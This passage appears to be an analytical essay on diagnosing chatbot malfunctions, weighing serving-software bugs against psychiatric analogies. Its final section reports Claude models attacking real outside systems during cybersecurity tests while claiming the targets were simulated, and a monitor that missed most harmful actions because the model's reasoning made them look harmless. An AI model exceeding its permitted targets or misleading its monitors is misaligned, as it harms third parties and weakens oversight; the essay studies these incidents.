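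At least one fault remained after the investigation. From 1 October, a security change in Codex could remove settings that other programs use to find the software libraries they need. According to John Zachary Fitch, who traced the fault, these programs often loaded a different library and ran much more slowly instead of stopping with a clear error. He reported the cause on 8 January 2026 with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI's developers merged a fix the next day. An agent with this fault might spend a long time on a simple job or give up on it, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

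### What a diagnosis from symptoms would have said

The GPT-2 experiment suggested that noise makes neighbouring words less related, while lost context makes an answer drift from its topic. Applied to the incidents with a published cause, this gives the following diagnoses:

| Incident | Symptom | Likely diagnosis from the symptom | Actual fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Strings of unrelated words | Noise in word choice | Wrong arithmetic on some GPUs |
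| Claude, 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | Noise in word choice | A server setting that made rare tokens probable |
| Claude, 2025 | Poorer answers, varying between attempts | Noise in word choice | A compiler bug that dropped the best token |
| Claude, 2025 | Poorer answers, often several in a row | Unclear | Requests sent to servers meant for very long contexts |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices | Lost context | Software that kept deleting earlier reasoning |
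| Claude Code, 2026 | Less intelligent answers | Unclear | Less reasoning by default |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Worse code | Unclear | An instruction to write briefly |

The diagnosis is roughly right in four of the seven cases and inconclusive in the other three. But engineers couldn't have worked out what to repair even from a correct diagnosis. The three cases that look like noise needed three different fixes, and turning down the temperature would not have properly fixed any of them. "Lost context" describes the Claude Code bug well, but it would also describe a model with damaged attention or a program that cut off the start of every conversation.

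Repetition is an especially poor guide to the fault. In Naoe and colleagues' experiment it was a sign of pruning, so an engineer who relied on that result in April 2026 might have wrongly suspected that Claude's weights were damaged.

The diagnoses in the table were made after the causes were known, when it is easy to pick one that fits. A fairer test would give engineers only the faulty transcripts and ask them to name the fault. When Roll and colleagues had a classifier identify deliberate damage in a similar test, it did only slightly better than guessing. Diagnosing an incident in a real service should be even harder, because many more faults are possible.

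The seven cases are not a fair sample either. Companies can publish a cause only after they have found it, and they may be more willing to publish an engineering mistake than a flaw in a model they are still selling. None of the seven faults was in the weights, but we can't infer from this how often weights are the cause in general.

### When faults overlap

Even a reliable list of symptoms for each fault would be of limited use when several faults occur together. During the 2025 incident, different Claude models had different combinations of bugs:

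| Model | Wrong server | Rare tokens made probable | Best token dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 25 August to 2 September | 26 August to 5 September (probable) |
| Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | No | 25 to 28 August | No |
| Haiku 3.5 | No | No | 26 August to 5 September |
| Opus 3 | No | No | Until 12 September (probable) |

For about a week, a Sonnet 4 user could have run into any of the three bugs. One user might report Chinese characters, another a run of weak answers, and a third nothing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's description of "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". An engineer looking for one cause of all the complaints would not have found it, because there were three.

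Overlapping faults also make it hard to tell whether a repair worked. When Anthropic corrected the server setting on 2 September, Sonnet 4 still had the other two problems, so users would have kept complaining even though the repair worked. When Anthropic restored Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 7 April 2026, the software kept deleting earlier reasoning for another three days.

Faults can also cancel out in a measurement. A service with both a high temperature and a short memory span could score as normal on the distance between neighbouring words and still produce clearly abnormal text.

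Separating complaints by model, platform and date works better than averaging them. Haiku 3.5 had only the compiler bug, so complaints about it showed that bug's symptoms more clearly than complaints about Sonnet 4 did. To separate complaints this way, the company must record which model version, server and settings produced each answer.

### What to check first

A user's first reaction is often to start a new conversation, which is also Schulz and Scheuber's test for whether a problem lies in the context or the weights. This test can mislead in a deployed service, because a new conversation may reach a different server and work normally even though nothing was wrong with the old context. If the problem continues, the cause may be a bug on every server rather than the weights. The incidents suggest that it is more reliable to check the software first and the weights last.

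The first step is to send the exact tokens that led to the bad answer to a reference system, which has the same weights but runs on hardware and software known to work. If the reference system answers well, the serving software is probably at fault. ChatGPT's bug affected only certain GPU configurations, so a reference system with a different configuration should have answered normally.

One clean replay is weak evidence that a system has no fault, because many faults are intermittent. If a bug affects one request in 20, there is a 60% chance that ten replays on the faulty system will all be clean, and it takes 59 replays to bring that chance below 5%. The compiler bug was even harder to reproduce, because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there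 as a precaution. Some replays also need to run on the original hardware and settings, since a bug that appears only there will not show up on the reference system.

In the second check, the engineer gives both systems the same finished text and compares the probabilities they assign to each token. The random draw has no effect because the text is already fixed. Small differences are normal, since different chips round numbers differently, but large ones mean that one system is calculating wrongly.

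If the probabilities agree, the fault may be in how the system samples tokens from them. Over 100 positions where the most likely token has a 90% chance, a healthy system should choose a different token about ten times. If it does so 40 times, something is removing the most likely token. Detectors that flag fabricated answers by checking whether repeated answers disagree might also react to this fault, but they could misclassify it as missing knowledge.

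A company can run part of this check automatically before every release. Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug printed its results without checking them. An automatic test could compare the approximate list of the most probable tokens with an exact one and fail if the best token were missing. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method, which is slightly slower.

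If the reference system gives the same bad answer, the third check is to inspect the context the model received, which may differ from the conversation on the user's screen. Replaying the input would not have exposed the Claude Code bug, because the reference system would have received the same incomplete conversation. Printing that conversation would have shown that the reasoning was missing, and restoring it would have shown whether its loss explained the forgetfulness. This is also the stage to look for persona drift caused by the earlier conversation.

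This check also includes the product's instructions, settings and tool results. Anthropic found the instruction that made Claude's code worse by removing lines one at a time and rerunning its tests. It could also rule out the serving software at once, because customers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected.

The weights or the training become likely suspects only if the problem persists on a working system with a correct and complete context. In *Where the goblins came from*, for example, OpenAI traces a model's odd habit of bringing up goblins to training rewards that encouraged it in certain situations. The model then carried the habit over to unrelated ones. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex with GPT-5.5 after removing every line about goblins from its instructions. Those lines were apparently meant to suppress the habit, so anyone can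 run the model with and without them to see how much of it comes from training.

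## Where does the comparison with mental illness break down?

Like psychiatrists, engineers who diagnose a chatbot from its output face the problem that one symptom can have many causes. Lanillos and colleagues call this equifinality. They also describe multifinality, in which one cause leads to different symptoms in different people. Both make it harder to draw conclusions about a patient from a damaged network.

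### Many faults, one symptom

Modellers have produced something like a hallucination by overloading a memory network, pruning it, weakening its input, giving its expectations too much precision, or letting its messages circulate. If these five explanations start out equally likely and each would certainly produce the symptom, then after we see the symptom, each still has a one-in-five chance of being correct.

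Part of the variety may come from the types of network that modellers use. Lanillos and colleagues found that most models concentrate on one simplified effect, usually determined by the type of network. For example, a modeller can exceed the limited capacity of a memory network or set the precision wrongly in a predictive network.

Researchers have also used the same faults (changed gain, an imbalance between excitation and inhibition, and badly weighted evidence) to explain both autism and schizophrenia, although hallucinations and delusions are not typical of autism. Anyone who proposes one of these faults for both disorders still has to explain why a particular person develops one disorder and not the other.

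Teufel and Fletcher make a similar complaint about Bayesian models, which combine expectation with evidence. Different researchers have used them to explain hallucinations by strong priors, weak priors and circular messages, so success with one explanation is little evidence for the framework as a whole. They also use an example to show why the cause matters. Two runners both use too much oxygen at a given speed, one because of a poor stride and the other because of a weak cardiovascular system. The measurement helps predict how each will do in a race, but a coach can't tell from it how to train them.

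The best reply is to test the explanations against each other. One popular theory was that patients with delusions decide early in the bead-guessing task because they expect gathering more evidence to be burdensome. When modellers added this burden to their equations as a separate quantity, it did not account for the patients' choices, and noise in decision-making explained them better. Teufel and Fletcher want models to be "breakable" in this way, meaning specific enough for a result to prove them wrong.

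Some of the work on damaged networks meets this standard. Hoffman's group compared hyperlearning with seven other faults, and tests on patients confirmed the predictions about faces and words that Plaut and Behrmann made with their network. The objection applies much more strongly to a study that introduces one fault, finds one symptom and does no further tests.

Even a fair comparison of candidate faults assumes that one of them is the main cause of the disorder. Teufel and Fletcher point out that a psychiatric diagnosis may group people whose similar symptoms have different causes. If schizophrenia is such a diagnosis, the fault that best fits the average patient may not be the main fault in any patient.

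### The Donkey Kong transistor

If a network loses an ability after a researcher removes a part, that doesn't prove the part's function was to provide that ability. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this kind of inference on a machine that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, disabled one transistor at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

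Disabling a transistor made no difference in somewhat under half of cases, stopped all three games in about as many, and stopped only one game in others. The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed are not specialized for that game. Each does something much simpler, such as helping to add two numbers, and Donkey Kong may depend on that operation when the other games do not. A neuroscientist who found a similar result in a brain might wrongly conclude that the damaged part was dedicated to one task.

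Whole games are a crude test, which was part of the trouble. A researcher who tested addition directly would have had a better chance of finding the adding circuit. But that approach only helps a researcher who already suspects that the chip adds numbers, and nobody has a complete list of the operations to test in a language model.

Removal can also cause errors that have nothing to do with what the part contributed. Suppose a unit's output always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, and the next part of the network has learned to subtract 5 from it and work with the result, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If a researcher sets the unit's output to zero, the result is −5. That is 50 times larger in magnitude than any value in training, so the next part may produce nonsense. Setting the output to its average of 5 would remove the same information but keep the result in its usual range. Conversely, an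 important part can appear useless when removed because another part takes over its work.

Engineers therefore need more than a lesion to establish what a part does. They can replace its activity with an average, or with its activity from a different prompt, and predict how the output should change. The work on Claude's "known answer" features gave stronger evidence than a simple lesion would, because strengthening and suppressing the features had opposite effects.

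The objection matters less when the purpose is to model a patient. A stroke also leaves the surviving brain with signals it has never received before, and the modeller wants to know what the damage does, regardless of what the lost tissue used to do. But many patients have had months or years to adapt by the time researchers test them, while most lesioned models get no time to adapt. This may be one reason damaged language models rarely show the symptom profiles of people with aphasia.

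### Experience, distress and time

Clinical terms also imply things that no pattern of errors can establish, such as experience and conviction. Most people with a psychiatric diagnosis are distressed or struggle with daily life. DSM-5 also requires two weeks of symptoms for major depression and six months of disturbance for schizophrenia. A chatbot whose weights stay fixed has no comparable history, unless its new conversations include text from earlier ones.

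Modellers can reply that they define a symptom by its function, meaning what brings it about and what it leads to. Here is how that might work for four clinical terms:

| Term | A definition that a machine could meet | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Formal thought disorder | Connected speech whose parts do not fit together | Little, since clinicians rate it from speech |
| Hallucination | A report of an input that is absent | The experience of perceiving it |
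| Delusion | A false claim that survives contrary evidence and guides action | Conviction, and what the belief means to the person |
| Depression | Persistently hopeless and self-critical answers | Suffering, and changes in sleep, appetite and energy |

The definition of hallucination is too broad, because a smoke alarm that goes off in clean air would meet it. It works better if it also requires that the false report come from what the system has learned to expect and that the rest of the system treat the report as real input. The narrower definition excludes the smoke alarm but could still include a speech network that reports words in silence. It covers the mechanism that a theory of hallucination needs to explain, but not what it is like to hear a hostile voice.

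So little of the comparison holds for depression that calling a model "depressed" is misleading. A model that gives hopeless answers may be useful for studying how one kind of statement leads to another, but researchers can describe it as a model that gives hopeless answers.

A definition by function also has to specify whose purposes count. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) catalogues 32 AI dysfunctions under psychiatric-sounding names. It counts a persistent departure from "normative or intended operation" as a pathology if the departure seriously impairs the system's function, reliability or alignment with human goals. This is a sensible definition of a fault in a product. Psychiatry deliberately avoids the equivalent for people, and DSM-5 states that a conflict with society is not in itself a mental disorder. A model that competently pursues a goal its developers dislike is dangerous,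 but calling it ill suggests that something in it has broken down, which may not be true.

### Illness or imitation?

In 2022 a Google engineer released conversations in which the company's language model LaMDA wrote that being turned off "would be like death". *Psychopathia Machinalis* offers "Existential Anxiety" as one possible diagnosis. But LaMDA had learned from human writing, in which many people fear death and many fictional machines fear being switched off. An undamaged model with no inner state resembling fear could therefore have produced the same sentence.

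Imitation was hardly a problem with Hoffman's grid or DISCERN, because neither had learned anything about patients. Giving damaged and undamaged copies of a language model the same prompt does not rule out imitation, because the damage itself might make the model more likely to write like a character it has read about. The researchers who steered twelve models towards symptoms of depression and mania responded to this objection but could not rule out imitation.

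To test whether a damaged model is merely imitating mental illness, researchers could train a model on text without patients' speech or descriptions of mental illness, then damage it in the usual way. If the symptom still appeared, imitation would be an unlikely explanation. An easier test is to look for features that a novelist would be unlikely to include. For example, GPT-2 with a short memory span produced neighbouring words that were unusually close in meaning, a pattern found in patients' speech but in few fictional portraits of mental illness. Imitation explains a detail like that less well than it explains a dramatic statement about voices or death.

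A model that imitates a paranoid character can be as harmful as one with a damaged component, since both may give the same bad advice, but engineers need different remedies for them. Reminding the model of its role as an assistant may end an imitation that began in the conversation, but it won't repair a faulty chip.

### Do psychiatric names help?

*Psychopathia Machinalis* uses the name "Parasymulaic Mimesis" for a model's imitation of disturbed human behavior learned from its training text. It also uses "Obsessive-Computational Disorder" for pointless loops of reasoning and "Synthetic Confabulation" for fabricated answers. The paper presents the comparison with mental illness as an analogy and does not claim that machines suffer. It argues that shared names would help people discuss failures, anticipate new ones and choose remedies.

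The researchers drew the list from published research and public reports of odd AI behavior, which they sorted by theme and matched to ideas from psychiatry. They then asked 12 colleagues to diagnose 20 short cases, choosing from three names for each. On average, the colleagues chose the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. Two participants who considered themselves experts agreed well, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

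The 83.8% is less impressive than it looks, because each person's own choice counted towards the most popular answer. Twelve people picking at random from three names would match the group's most popular answer about 48% of the time. The choices also came with short definitions. One case described a ChatGPT bug that showed people the titles of other users' conversations, and one of the three choices was "Leaks data between user sessions". Agreement on such a case shows that people can match two descriptions of the same event.

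The participants also could not answer that none of the names fitted. That answer would have been reasonable for the case about an engineer who founded a church to worship AI, since the unusual behavior was a person's. "Parasymulaic Mimesis" was never among the choices, so the pilot did not test whether participants could tell imitation from malfunction.

Most importantly, the participants did not have to identify a cause or choose a remedy. A timing error in the software that temporarily stored data caused the leak of titles, and the catalogue's name for such leaks, "Cross-Session Context Shunting", would not have helped anyone find it. "Synthetic Confabulation" is too broad a label, since it covers false answers that need different remedies.

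Doctors named many syndromes long before they knew what caused them, and the names helped them collect similar cases. An AI company could benefit from using the catalogue to sort its incidents in the same way. But Teufel and Fletcher note that psychiatrists themselves widely criticize their diagnostic system for grouping conditions by symptoms. A catalogue with the same structure could have the same weakness. Engineers also have an advantage over psychiatrists, because they can inspect and rerun the system.

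Researchers could test whether psychiatric names help engineers find and repair faults. They would give two groups of engineers the same incidents, with causes known to the researchers but hidden from the engineers. One group would get psychiatric names and the other plain descriptions such as "repeats itself after a long pause". If the first group did not find the faults faster or choose better repairs, the names would not be helping.

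Describing AI failures in clinical terms may harm people with psychiatric disorders. Many already face the belief that they are incoherent, unreachable or dangerous. Headlines about "schizophrenic" computers reduce an illness to garbled output, and a catalogue that lists delusions and obsessions alongside machines that discard human values may strengthen the association with danger. Researchers who compare networks with patients can keep using clinical terms, because their research is about the illness. The terms are unnecessary in an incident report about a chatbot, where "incoherent text" is kinder and more precise than "psychosis".

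### The simulation that wasn't

"Delusion" is harder to dismiss for several Claude models that took harmful actions against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a set-up mistake had given the models access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents in July and explained that Claude seemed to have acted because it believed its targets were part of the simulation.

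In September 2026 Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. (A further case, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), is separate, because the British testers had given the model internet access on purpose.)

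The most serious of the four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and interpreted real organizations' reactions as scripted parts of the exercise. When the researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to other copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% of it that way.

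This looks very much like a false belief that survives contrary evidence. The comparison with delusion is useful up to a point, because it suggests testing whether better evidence would change the model's mind, and whether that would change its behavior. Anthropic did this by going back to points shortly before the harmful steps, editing the transcript and letting the model continue:

| Change to the transcript | What the model did |
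|---|---|
| Added signs that the surroundings were real | Acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Stated outright that the target was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Added a reminder of the permitted targets just before the next step | Stopped in 90% of runs |
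| Added the same reminder three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

The first result counts against delusion as an explanation. If a false belief had been driving the behavior, the model should have become more cautious as it began to write that the target might be real. The second result shows that the model's view of reality did affect its behavior once the evidence was conclusive, but few delusions would end because of a single line of text. The reminders suggest that the model's own recent actions also led it to continue, whatever it wrote about its surroundings.

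The model may not have held a stable belief at all. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise. Soon after settling on its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers. That figure later fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% after a program condensed the transcript. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it usually went back to insisting that everything was simulated.

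The researchers also looked for unspoken doubts in the model's internal activity. In 19% of the actions where the model referred to a simulation, a tool that translates this activity into words gave some indication that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output can be made up. If the doubts were genuine, they would be another reason not to use the word "delusion", which implies conviction.

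Another of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding evidence that the business was real hardly changed how often the model acted against the company's system (67% of runs, compared with 69%). A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and the model then mostly read things without changing them. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's mistake was about permission, so an engineer who had diagnosed a delusion about reality would have tried to correct a belief that was already right.

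Calling the behavior a "delusion" also places the whole fault in the model, even though the testers supplied the false premise. A pilot who has been told he is in a flight simulator is not deluded if he takes risks he would never take in the air, though he is reckless if he ignores mounting signs that the plane is real. In a later test that really was simulated, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs it correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. The same habit of reasoning would therefore count as a delusion in one test but not in the other.

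Anthropic instead describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness. These terms also come from human psychology, but they focus on how the model handles evidence and risk, which researchers can measure and train. The company found no single root cause, but it did test a version of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks designed to teach limits, including impossible ones where only giving up earned a reward. That version scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

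The model's claims about a simulation also misled a second AI system that was monitoring it, which might remind a psychiatrist of a delusion shared by two people. When the monitor read the model's reasoning along with its actions, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning made them look harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the record of actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.
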